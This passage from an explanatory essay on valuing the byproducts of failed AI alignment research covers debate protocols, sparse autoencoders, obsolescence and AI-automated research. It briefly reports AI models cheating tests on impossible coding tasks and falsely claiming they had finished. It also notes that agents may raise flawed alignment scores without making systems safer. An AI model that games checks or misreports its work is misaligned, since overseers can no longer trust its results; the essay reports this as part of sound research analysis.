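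Unlike MIRI's account, theirs gave outsiders a specific flaw to work on. A 2024 protocol avoided it by making debaters write out their whole argument, which gave up much of debate's efficiency. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) restored the step-by-step method with different roles. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If the prover has hidden an error so well that neither side can find it, the estimator can give the smaller claims low probabilities, and the prover cannot show that any particular one is unreasonable.

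Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average without using much more computation than a dishonest prover. The tradeoff is that the protocol also rejects some correct arguments. An honest prover needs a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion still holds after small changes in the probabilities of its parts. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. Some of the researchers later found and corrected the error.

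The 2020 finding therefore did change research decisions, though reaching this answer took about five years. Funders who read the finding as proof that debate could never work would have been mistaken, and might have withdrawn money from the work that got around the problem. An analyst crediting the finding with the new protocol should count only the improvement over what researchers would have designed without the finding, and leave out the part that the later grants paid for.

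### What happened to sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's negative results for sparse autoencoders, a method for finding readable features inside a network, had a quicker effect. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing whether the method helped detect harmful requests. They trained detectors on one set of prompts, then tried them on different data that included new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

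A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the network's internal activity, was almost perfect even on the new data. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not learn the original examples. One using about 20 features learned them but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data. Training the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind did not treat this as decisive. They wrote that no single negative result should change anyone's mind very much, and that it was extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. But other groups had found similar problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, for example, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched several of the method's apparent successes with simpler tools. The DeepMind team therefore gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority,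 but kept them for uses such as finding errors in datasets.

By December 2025 the team had shifted its wider strategy from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards practical safety problems, with progress measured by tests on specific tasks, as Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes. The team had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, largely improving how accurately they reconstructed a network's activity. It later concluded that this work had taught it little about whether autoencoders were useful, and that it would have learned faster from practical tests. Some of the research budget was therefore spent on learning something the team could have learned earlier and for less money.

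*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts 30 to 60 full-time researchers in this practical kind of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. At the $500,000 a year that CAIS's modellers assumed for a talented scientist, $40 million pays for 80 researcher-years, or one to three years of work by a group that size. The analyst's figure is therefore plausible for a result that redirects an entire small field. But the negative results did not redirect all of these researchers. The DeepMind team changed course partly because newer models showed more behaviour worth studying, and some of the researchers would have done practical work anyway.

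Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) drew a narrower lesson. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, they point out that the method did badly when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, but argue that it is still a powerful way to find concepts nobody thought to look for, such as what makes people click on a headline. Basic research has also continued. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports signs that autoencoders can detect concepts missing from their training data.

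*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* disputes the new strategy, arguing that comparing interpretability with simpler methods on practical tasks favours work that improves the score over work that leads to understanding. If that is right, some of the redirected effort has gone to worse projects, and the gain per dollar could be negative. Nobody has measured that gain, so the case is good evidence that negative results can change decisions but much weaker evidence that the new decisions are better.

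### Failure as a reason to halt AI development

The most ambitious claim for a failed agenda is that it could help show that alignment is too hard and that governments should therefore stop the development of more powerful AI. This could do far more good than moving $40 million. Suppose a halt would cut catastrophe risk from 20% to 10%, or by 1,000 bp. A negative result that raised the chance of a halt by one percentage point would then be worth 10 bp, as much as the invented agenda's main goal.

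At a probability of 15%, this would add 1.5 bp to the ladder, raising the total from 12.5 to 14 bp. The cost would fall to about $1.43 million per basis point, below the funder's limit of $1.5 million. An increase of just over half a percentage point would reverse the funder's decision, and nobody can estimate such a small political effect with any confidence.

Even so, there is a serious case for collecting this evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, argues that losing control of an AI more powerful than humans would be irreversible, so developers may not be able to learn by trial and error. She recommends that a government-run project continually assess how hard alignment is and remain able to abandon a rapid build. If the project found out in time that it was not on track, it could stop before a catastrophe.

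MIRI has followed this reasoning furthest. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) said it had prioritized policy and communications over research and wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. One reason it gave was the slow progress of alignment research, including its own.

One commenter on the update doubted that the evidence was strong enough. The commenter estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 people had tried to develop original approaches to the core problem, and that many shared basic assumptions. Physicists once spent decades searching for the ether because they shared a mistaken idea of absolute rest, and progress came quickly after Einstein dropped that idea. If the attempts at alignment failed because of a shared mistake, several failures are little more informative than one.

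It is also unclear whether decision-makers would respond to stronger evidence. MIRI considered its policy efforts very unlikely to succeed but thought its other options were worse. It attributed the growing interest of policymakers and the public largely to the release of ChatGPT and to warnings from prominent scientists. MIRI's failed research helped change its priorities, but nothing in the update suggests that the research influenced a government. People who want to continue building AI can also blame a failure on the team or its method, and often nobody can prove them wrong.

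People who accept the evidence may still disagree about the response. Großmann criticises MIRI's call to stop AI development until someone solves alignment, because he doesn't think anyone can solve it once and for all. He wants technical work to continue alongside political and social measures. Another commenter on MIRI's update worried that MIRI could lose the credibility it needed for its other warnings if it based its case on how hard alignment is, and research then appeared to make progress, whether real or not.

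A response would be more likely if a rule tied decisions to the evidence in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends formal checkpoints at which a project must show that it is safe to continue, and a board with the power to stop it. Under such a rule, a failed agenda could lead to a halt by leaving developers without the safety argument they needed. If the rule instead required a halt only after someone proved that the danger was too great, one more failure would rarely be enough. The analyst knows of no checkpoint that depends on the invented agenda, so she leaves the possible halt out of the 2 bp and mentions it in a note.

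### The same lesson under two headings

She also needs to check whether she has already counted the negative result as a byproduct. The obfuscated-arguments problem is both a concept that later researchers use and a negative result about debate. If its only effect is to steer people away from certain debate protocols, listing it under both headings counts one benefit twice.

On the invented ladder, the tool, the concept and the researchers are worth 3 bp together, and a clear negative result is worth 2 bp. The concept adds only 0.5 bp to the tool and the researchers, and if it only names the negative result, the 2 bp already includes that 0.5 bp. An ending with all four is then worth at most 4.5 bp, rather than the full 5 bp. The analyst used 4 bp when she split the row for such endings, which deducts another 0.5 bp for other overlaps. For instance, the trained researchers might have persuaded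 the same funders to change course without a published result.

If the concept has a separate use, she can count that as well. A company that never planned to use debate might still use what Barnes and Christiano learned to design better checks on long AI-written reports. That benefit would remain even if every funder ignored the negative result.

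## How long byproducts stay useful as AI changes

A company that checks AI-written reports in five years will be checking the work of very different AI systems from today's. The analyst has already reduced the joint value of the tool, the concept and the trained researchers from 3 bp to 1.8 bp to reflect the reasons the agenda might fail, but still assumes that they stay as useful as they were when the programme ended.

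Byproducts could lose value in two ways. First, the dominant kind of AI may change. For example, a program for reading the internal activity of one type of network may not work on the next type. Second, AI systems may become able to produce something just as good for very little money. The original byproduct would still reduce risk, but the grant would deserve little credit, because the world would soon have had an equivalent anyway.

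### A yearly survival rate

Let a be the chance, in any one year, that AI changes so much that a byproduct stops applying, and b the chance that AI becomes able to reproduce it cheaply. If the two are independent and stay constant, the expected share of its value left after t years is

[(1 − a) × (1 − b)]^t

If a is 10% and b is 11%, byproducts keep about 80% of their usefulness each year, so about a third is left after five years.

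People use most byproducts over several years, so the analyst needs the average over that time. If s is the share that survives each year, and use is spread evenly over n years, the average is

(s + s² + … + sⁿ) / n

If byproducts lose 20% of their usefulness each year, they retain an average of (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 + 0.33) / 5, or about 54%, over five years. Their value falls from 1.8 to about 1.0 basis points (bp). The ladder's total falls from 12.0 to 11.7 bp, and the cost rises to about $1.71 million per bp.

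She can easily count the same loss twice when making this correction. Her 1.8 bp already includes a low value for endings in which powerful AI arrives too soon for anyone to use the byproducts, so the yearly loss should cover only less drastic changes. If she has also assumed that another group would write a similar tool two years later, she already gives the tool no credit after those two years, whether or not AI could also reproduce it.

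The 54% also depends on the three byproducts becoming useless together. That is reasonable if the whole approach to building AI changes, but the byproducts may instead become easy to reproduce one at a time. Their overlap would then preserve some of their value, because if the tool became useless, the researchers could still catch many of the problems it would have caught. If each byproduct had an independent 80% chance of staying useful each year, her earlier estimates of the overlap imply that the set would keep about 67% of its value over five years, or 1.2 bp. She uses the more cautious 1.0 bp.

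### The 20% research discount

CAIS also used a rate of 20% a year in its model of research years, but for a different purpose. It assumed that research done next year is worth 20% less than the same amount done now. New subfields of machine learning often grow exponentially at first, CAIS argued, so someone who joins a field of three people can influence its direction far more than someone who joins a field of 300. It thought that if work on the inner mechanisms of neural networks had begun a year earlier, that field might now have 20% more researchers. It considered even a 30% discount plausible.

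Over eight years, roughly the time a second-year undergraduate needs to finish a PhD, the discount compounds to

0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

so one year of research now is worth about six years of research then. The modellers compared this with the view of someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, perhaps because the best safety work needs more advanced models and better concepts. For that person, one year of research now is worth only 0.23 of a year in eight years' time. The two views differ by a factor of about 26, which could decide whether a funder should train students or pay people who can already do the work.

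In 2014, Ord found it plausible that very early research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth of later research. His reasons for waiting were that early researchers may work on the wrong risk or solution, that someone else may do the same work anyway, and that later tools may make it much easier. He expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. A tenfold difference over 30 years means research becomes about 8% more valuable each year. The case for waiting is weaker if powerful AI is only a few years away, because there is less time to learn what to work on.

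Ord also noted that some research has to happen in sequence, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next, and that this is a reason to start early. He was least certain about this reason, and the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of only a couple of years.

CAIS's discount is a poor guide to how quickly a finished tool goes out of date, because it combines obsolescence with neglectedness, meaning how few people are working on a subject. The two push in opposite directions. Suppose finished research loses 10% of its usefulness each year until powerful AI arrives. Work done next year will then be fresher when people need it, which makes it worth about 11% more than work done now. To reach an overall discount of 20%, the growth of the field would have to reduce the value of next year's work by 28%, since

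0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8

Faster obsolescence would therefore lower CAIS's discount but raise the analyst's yearly loss. It is a coincidence that both are 20%.

### Other estimates of the yearly loss

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) treats obsolescence separately. Its model tracks a stock of safety research, which includes knowledge, skilled people and safe models. Spending adds to the stock, which loses a fixed percentage each year as research becomes irrelevant or people forget it. Cook's best guess for this loss was about 3% a year, with a range of 1% to 20%. He also guessed that if advanced AI did not arrive until 2050, between 1% and 30% of research on 2022 language models would still be useful, which implies a yearly loss of roughly 4% to 15%.

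Cook said he had spent at least five minutes on each of the model's inputs, and sometimes only five. He expected influence over AI developers to fade much faster than research, halving in under three years, because the companies that safety advocates know may fall behind others. If the invented agenda's most useful byproduct were a good relationship with one company, a 20% yearly loss might be slightly too low.

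Economists have better data on commercial software and research. *Measuring Depreciation of Intangibles* (2024) uses the decline in online searches to estimate that software loses 13.4% to 19.4% of its value a year, less than the 20% to 25% that statistical agencies usually assume. In *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, Li and Hall (2016) found that research in American high-tech industries generally loses value faster than the traditional assumption of 15% a year. But Li and Hall measured the research's value to the firm that paid for it, which falls when rivals catch up, whereas the funder of a safety tool usually benefits when other alignment groups copy it.

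| Yearly loss | Basis | Share kept over five years | Byproducts worth | Ladder total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Cook's guess for safety research | 91% | 1.6 bp | 12.0 bp |
| 15% | Traditional assumption for business research | 63% | 1.1 bp | 11.8 bp |
| 20% | The analyst's assumption | 54% | 1.0 bp | 11.7 bp |
| 40% | Very fast automation | 28% | 0.5 bp | 11.5 bp |

The programme costs between $1.67 million and $1.74 million per basis point at these four rates. The funder's limit is $1.5 million, so it would reject the programme in every case.

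### What has lasted so far

A single rate hides large differences between byproducts. When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's Agent Foundations research in 2016, before making its small grant, there was a strong consensus among its technical advisers that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. The leading AI systems are now based on deep learning, and ten of the 20 years remain.

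The research questions have stayed useful longer than the results. One of the five results MIRI submitted was about how a system could reason reliably about computations like its own. Demski, who co-wrote another of the five, now works on a closely related problem in his research on self-modifying AI. MIRI's early explanation of why alignment is difficult also remained useful to people who never used its mathematics.

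Learning from human preferences stayed useful through a much bigger change in AI. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of an AI agent and asked which they preferred. They trained a second model to predict these choices and used its predictions to reward the agent, which learned to play Atari games or move a simulated robot. Developers later replaced the clips with pairs of written answers, and the method became RLHF, a standard way to train chatbots. The game-playing agents are of little use for training chatbots, but the method carried over because it needs only two outputs that a person can compare.

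Debate and iterated amplification, both proposed in 2018, are two other examples. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, still treats them as leading ideas for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. Neither method is ready for the hardest judgements about safety. Existing versions rely on one person being able to judge each small part of a problem correctly, and they have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

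The other example is a measure from 2023 called "performance gap recovered". Suppose a weak model scores 60 on a test, and a strong model trained on correct answers scores 80. If the strong model scores 70 when trained only on the weak model's answers, it has recovered half of the gap. In 2026, AI agents were doing research to raise this score, so the measure has stayed useful through a change in who does the research.

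The methods and measures that lasted assume little about how an AI system works inside. CAIS's modellers similarly expected benchmarks and safety tests to remain useful even if a new kind of AI replaced today's. Tools that depend on one convenient feature of current models are less likely to last. For example, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes tools that read this reasoning less effective.

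The analyst can't use these examples to estimate how often byproducts last, because people remember the ones that did. They are more useful for comparing her three byproducts. If her concept is a way of testing any system's outputs, she could assume it loses perhaps 10% of its value each year, which would make its total value over five years 74% of what it would be with no loss. If her tool reads one company's current model, a yearly loss of 40% might be more realistic.

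### When AI can do the work again

Until recently, a funder could assume that a proof or a large piece of software would remain expensive to reproduce. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science, and in November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. If AI can prove results like these, it can probably prove many of the intermediate results from a failed alignment proof.

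Companies are automating much of their own research as well. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced public measures of this automation, including the share of research and development that AI performs. The company estimates that its model Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

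According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude investigate how staff and AI carried them out. Separate copies of Claude then rated the level of automation. The 26% in the title, the reported share of Anthropic's internal AI research and development led by Claude, is therefore partly Claude's assessment of its own role, and would be too high if Claude overrated itself.

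METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also provides outside evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it studied the company's internal data and interviewed staff, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave increases of between 1.1 and 2.9 times. It is unclear how far these results apply to more complicated work.

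For the analyst's tool, what matters is how much it would cost to build again. Earlier she supposed that the tool would save five other groups $1 million in total, worth 0.5 bp at the agenda's original price of $2 million per basis point. If AI makes the programming 20 times cheaper and nothing else costs money, the saving falls to $50,000, or 0.025 bp. But part of the cost may lie in deciding what to measure and checking the results. If that part is 30% and does not get cheaper, the remaining saving is

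(30% + 70%/20) × $1 million = $335,000

or about 0.17 bp. The tool loses two thirds of this value instead of 95%.

Checking software may well remain laborious. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) quotes a company's warning that its teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. If so, a tool that several groups have used and corrected for years could be worth more than a new one with the same features, because people know where it fails.

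Lemmas are easier for AI to replace than good conjectures, because a computer can often check a proof. Choosing which lemma to prove is much harder to automate. ARC, for example, hopes to build a detector of misleading outputs but still has no precise conjecture to base it on. An AI that can prove almost any clear statement will not help much until a person or an AI finds the right statement to prove. A good conjecture from a failed agenda may therefore stay useful longer than many proofs.

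### Training people for work that AI now does

Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, conclude that leading companies have handed over to AI almost all the work of carrying out research tasks, such as writing code and preparing data. People still set the overall direction and approve important decisions. In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful part left to people was setting the direction. Anthropic also reported that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for human input.

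The analyst valued her 20 trainees by their share of all safety research. If AI takes over execution everywhere but people still make the main judgements, the trainees remain the same share of those making them, and her original estimate of 2 bp could still hold. If AI takes over the judgements too, their share falls almost to nothing. Pistillo and colleagues report that the companies expect AI to run the entire research process without people between 2027 and 2028. If that happened two years after the programme ended, the trainees would be worth only about 0.4 bp, as in her earlier estimate for early AI. She should not subtract this loss again from endings in which AI arrives too soon, because the loss and those endings may reflect the same event.

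The trainees' skills now matter more than their number. Junior researchers have usually developed judgement by running other people's experiments and seeing which ones failed. A programme that had them write code for three years may have trained them mainly in something AI can do, though it could also have taught them to recognise a misleading result. The funder can ask the team which decisions each junior researcher will make and who will review them.

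### The main goal's own odds

Automation may change the value of the main goal more than that of the byproducts. On Cotton-Barratt's curve for problems of unknown difficulty, $20 million had about a 2.1% chance of solving a problem on which the field had already spent $200 million. If AI lets the same money buy five times as much work, the chance becomes

ln(1 + 100/200) / ln(100) ≈ 8.8%

This would raise the value of the main goal from 10 bp to 44 bp if nobody else had access to the same AI. But other groups will also work faster, and one of them may solve the problem without the grant. ARIA called off its search for a specialised AI team for a similar reason. The main goal is worth more than the original 10 bp only if, in at least 23% of the cases where the programme succeeds, nobody else would have succeeded in time.

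| Successes that nobody else would have reached in time | Value of the main goal |
|---|---|
| 100% | 44 bp |
| 50% | 22 bp |
| 23% | 10 bp |
| 10% | 4.4 bp |

A funder could therefore have good reason to pay for a moonshot even if AI will soon make its byproducts worthless, or to reject one because AI will soon reach its main goal without the project. Anthropic's figures suggest that some of the new research capacity will go to safety. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work received 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and 12% of the portion used for research carried out by AI itself. The company called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally.

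The calculation also assumes that AI speeds up every part of the problem. Five times as much work may be realistic if the team is stuck on a long proof, but if it does not know which property to prove, its chance of success could stay close to 2% despite the extra computing power.

### Why human judgement may stay scarce

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives reasons to expect the second situation to be common. The paper distinguishes fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a more powerful model, from crisp ones, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on what counts as success. Improving an AI's capabilities involves many crisp tasks, because developers can change the training, run a test and try again. Alignment researchers have only indirect evidence and must judge how strong it is.

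Training AI to make these judgements is difficult because people judge badly too. If people reward research that looks convincing, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones they overlook. AI also makes some mistakes that a human reviewer would not expect. For instance, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. A reviewer who has to read far more research than before will have less time to notice such mistakes.

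AI models showed problems on simpler work in spring 2026. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both, and people can catch many such failures. The paper focuses more on errors in research that nobody knows how to check.

Some AI developers expect that training on more kinds of checkable tasks will also improve performance on fuzzy ones. Pistillo and colleagues cite reports that AI agents are already getting better at research judgement and at proposing their own experiments. The UK researchers reply that models write well because people can recognise and reward good writing, but people cannot do this for the hardest safety judgements. If they are right, the analyst should expect people's trained judgement to keep its value longer than software or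 lemmas. But scarce judgement can still be bad, and 20 people who all learned the same mistaken view of alignment could make the field worse.

A byproduct can also do harm for as long as people use it. At present, people design most measures of alignment, and AI agents increasingly work to improve the scores. If the invented agenda's concept becomes a measure with a hidden flaw, the agents may raise the score without making any system safer, and later studies that rely on the measure will share the error. The analyst's survival formula would count ten years of use as a success even if the measure was misleading. She needs to include the chance of a popular but misleading measure in the ladder's harm row, with a larger loss the longer people are likely to trust it.

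## How far to discount uncertain byproduct estimates

After cutting her estimate to allow for failure and obsolescence, the analyst values the tool, the concept and the trained researchers at 1.0 bp in total. Every number behind that figure is a guess, and many funders would cut the total again for that reason alone. It is easier to see when they should by starting from her original 3 bp and returning to the earlier cuts at the end.

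Uncertainty by itself does not lower an expected value. If the byproducts are equally likely to be worth 1, 2 or 6 bp, they are worth 3 bp on average, and a funder that cares only about expected value should treat them as if they were certain to be worth 3 bp.

The case for discounting uncertain byproduct estimates is that funders look for high ones, and an estimate can be high because the byproducts are valuable or because the analyst happened to err in the proposal's favour.

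### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if no single estimate is biased. They simulated a choice among three options whose estimates all had the same typical error. The size of the disappointment depends on how far apart the true values are. These are the figures from Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, with gaps and overestimates in standard deviations of the error:

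| Gap between true values | Chance of picking the best option | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The original paper had put the second overestimate at only 0.22.

Suppose three programmes would each leave byproducts worth 0.5 bp, and the estimates have a standard error of 3 bp. The highest of the three will average

0.5 + 0.85 × 3 ≈ 3 bp

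so the analyst's 3 bp is about what a funder would see from the luckiest of three ordinary programmes.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, points out that the option with the highest estimate may still be the right choice, even though the estimate is too high. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, that option is still the best bet. Choosing it works less well when some estimates are much less certain than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated 30 charities with the same range of true effects, half of them with estimates four times as uncertain as the rest. One of the uncertain charities came top 93% of the time. A donor who always chose the best-looking charity from the half with better evidence saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate overall. Moonshots are like the charities with the more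 uncertain estimates.

The bias can also enter a single estimate. According to the statistician's post, a planner who assumes that the best-looking option will be chosen at every decision, then averages the results, will overestimate the plan's value. In assigning 2 bp to a clear negative result, the analyst assumes that funders will move $40 million to something better. Suppose the old approach and the alternative are really equally good, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 bp per $10 million. Choosing whichever looks better will seem to gain about 0.56 bp per $10 million. For $40 million and a 50% chance that funders act, the spurious gain is about 1.1 bp, more than half of her figure.

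### Pulling an estimate toward a prior

Karnofsky proposed a remedy in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell. He was replying to donors who ranked charities by rough calculations. He compared a new restaurant whose three reviews average 5 stars with an older one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. Most people would trust the older one, because three reviews are weak evidence.

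A beer-rating site that he cites handles this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. The site's average is a prior, which is what someone should expect of a beer before seeing its reviews.

An estimate of a programme's value has no review count, so its weight has to come from the size of its likely error. Amodei worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's post. If true values and errors both follow normal distributions, then

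adjusted value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior average

w = 1 / (1 + (error / spread)²)

where the error is the standard deviation of the estimate's mistakes, and the spread is the standard deviation of true values among similar programmes. The "true value" here is the expected value that the analyst would settle on after a very long investigation. It is not the eventual result, which for the main goal will be 500 bp or nothing.

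Suppose byproducts like hers are worth 0.5 bp on average with a spread of 1 bp, and her estimate of 3 bp has an error of 3 bp. Then w is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and the adjusted value is

10% × 3 + 90% × 0.5 = 0.75 bp

This is a drastic cut, and better evidence would undo much of it. If she interviewed the likely users, still estimated 3 bp and reduced the error to 1 bp, the weight on her estimate would rise to 50% and the result to 1.75 bp.

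Karnofsky drew the stronger conclusion that bigger extravagant claims should count for less when their error grows in step with their size. If the prior average is 0 and the spread is 1, an estimate of X with an equally large error has an adjusted value of X/(X² + 1). That is 0.5 for an estimate of 1, but only about 0.1 for an estimate of 10 and 0.01 for one of 100.

The prior is the weak point. Karnofsky could not say whether a deworming charity belongs with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general, and he preferred openly stated intuition to a formula with doubtful inputs. For byproducts, a funder could estimate the spread by having two analysts value each proposal independently. Their disagreements show roughly how large the errors are, and

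true spread² = spread of the estimates² − error²

If estimates across many proposals have a standard deviation of 3.16 bp and their errors have a standard deviation of 3 bp, the true values have a standard deviation of 1 bp. But this method doesn't detect mistakes that both analysts make.

### If a few byproducts are worth far more than the rest

In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust estimates toward a prior, but he thought that normal and log-normal priors were wrong for some cases, including the most extreme claims. The shape matters a great deal. Suppose 99 programmes in 100 leave byproducts worth 0.4 bp, and the hundredth leaves something worth 10.4 bp. The average is still 0.5 bp and the spread still about 1 bp, but the adjusted values are very different:

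| Estimate (error of 3 bp) | Normal prior | One programme in 100 is exceptional |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bp | 0.75 bp | 0.41 bp |
| 10 bp | 1.45 bp | 6.7 bp |

An estimate of 3 bp now looks like an ordinary programme that was overestimated, while an estimate of 10 bp probably comes from an exceptional one. Errors can also be heavy-tailed, which titotal notes makes the curse worse. If analysts sometimes overestimate by 10 bp, the last figure in the table is much too high.

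Dickens (2016), in *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection*, applied Karnofsky's argument to whole causes. He assumed that true values and errors are log-normal, which means that ten times the typical value is as likely as a tenth of it. His unadjusted estimate for AI safety research was about 100 times his estimate for animal advocacy, but much less certain. After the adjustment, it was half the estimate for animal advocacy. To put AI safety ahead again by changing the prior, he had to widen the prior's spread to three orders of magnitude, which he thought was far too wide. He also noted that a Pareto prior, his second choice, makes uncertain options with high estimates look much better.

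Those inputs were one person's guesses from ten years ago, so they are weak evidence about which cause is better now. His later correction is more instructive. His model had at first rated one option, spreading good values among AI researchers, at least ten times better than anything else. He then found an arithmetic mistake of several orders of magnitude in the unadjusted estimate, and fixing it put the option slightly behind AI safety research. The adjustment had not kept the mistake from distorting the ranking, because it allows only for errors an analyst expects to make.

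Dickens added up a project's effects before adjusting them, unless they needed different priors. The analyst should do the same with her byproducts. If she adjusts the separate values of 2, 1 and 2 bp one at a time, each against a prior of 0.5 bp, she gets

0.65 + 0.55 + 0.65 = 1.85 bp

instead of 0.75 bp, largely because she has counted the prior three times.

### The main goal needs the same adjustment

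Adjusting for uncertainty cuts the byproducts' contribution to the ladder by three quarters, from 1.2 bp to 0.3 bp. A funder that adjusts only the byproducts will make them look negligible beside a main goal whose estimate is just as uncertain. To adjust the main goal too, the funder could assume that the main goals of comparable programmes are worth 2 bp on average. The 2% chance of success could easily be wrong by a percentage point, so 5 bp is a reasonable figure for the main goal's error.

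| Adjustment | Main goal | Byproducts | Byproducts' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 bp | 1.2 bp | 11% |
| Byproducts only | 10 bp | 0.3 bp | 3% |
| Both, with a spread of 5 bp for main goals | 6 bp | 0.3 bp | 5% |
| Both, with a spread of 1 bp for main goals | 2.3 bp | 0.3 bp | 12% |

In the last row, the adjustment cuts the total by more than three quarters but barely changes the byproducts' share. Shrinkage therefore matters most for deciding whether to fund the programme.

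### How errors multiply

The error of 3 bp was an assumption. Most estimates of byproducts are products of several guesses, and the adviser who measures donations in future-improvements has a rule for combining their uncertainties. Suppose there is a 50% chance that each true value lies between the guess divided by q and the guess multiplied by q. If the guesses are independent and log-normal, the factor for the product of two guesses with factors q and r is

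e^√((ln q)² + (ln r)²)

and for n guesses with the same factor it is q^√n. Four guesses that each have a factor of 1.3 give 1.3², or about 1.7. For the ratio of two such estimates, the factor is 1.7^√2, or about 2.1. An option that looks 2.1 times as good as another therefore has a 75% chance of really being better.

A factor of 1.3 is optimistic for byproducts. The tool's value depends on how likely other groups are to adopt it, how many do, how much risk each adoption removes and how long the tool lasts. If each of these guesses is uncertain by a factor of 3, their product is uncertain by a factor of 9. One agenda's byproducts would then have to look about 22 times as valuable as another's for there to be a 75% chance that they really are more valuable. If both estimates use the same figure for the risk removed per adoption, the uncertainty about that figure cancels out, and about 15 times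 is enough.

She can use these factors in the shrinkage formula by replacing the error and the spread with logarithms. Suppose a typical set of byproducts is worth 0.5 bp, and half of all sets are within a factor of 3 of that. Then

w = 1 / (1 + (ln 9 / ln 3)²) = 20%

and her 3 bp becomes 0.5 × 6^0.2, or about 0.72 bp. But that is a median. The average, which the ladder needs, is about 2.1 bp because of a small chance of very large values, and by the same reasoning it was already 1.9 bp before she estimated anything. Her estimate has added little, and the average depends mainly on rare cases about which she knows almost nothing.

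### Six researchers compare fifteen documents

*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) gives some indication of how large such errors are in practice. Six researchers in the effective altruism movement valued 15 pieces of writing, ranging from an internet forum comment to the paper in which Claude Shannon founded information theory. An app showed them two items at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other. Each researcher spent one to two hours on the task.

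The researchers broadly agreed on how to rank the items but not on how much their values differed. One thought the most valuable item was worth about 100,000 times as much as the least valuable (5.1 orders of magnitude), and another put the range at 12.6 orders of magnitude. The average was 7.6.

They also contradicted themselves. Three of Misha Yagudin's comparisons, chained together, implied that one document was 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly he said 33 times. Gavin Leech paid particular attention to consistency and was mostly consistent, but one set of his comparisons implied a 10-fold difference in value between two documents, and another set implied a 50,000-fold difference between the same two.

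Sempere had hoped to build a unit of research value from the answers, but decided that better ways of asking had to come first. He cautioned that the participants had little time and that some did not know whether "value" meant a document's total value, its Shapley value or the difference it made. Linch Zhang, one of the six, commented that he had little intuition for the impact of a piece of research unless he had thought about it deeply, because most of the impact depends on whether a few specific effects occur. Leech defended very wide ranges, arguing that a short wiki entry might have 100,000 times fewer readers than a famous book, a topic 1,000 times less important and 1,000 times fewer new points, for a combined difference of 11 orders of magnitude.

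These documents already existed, and Sempere expected future projects to be harder to value. The analyst's assumed error, which is as large as her 3 bp estimate, may therefore be too small.

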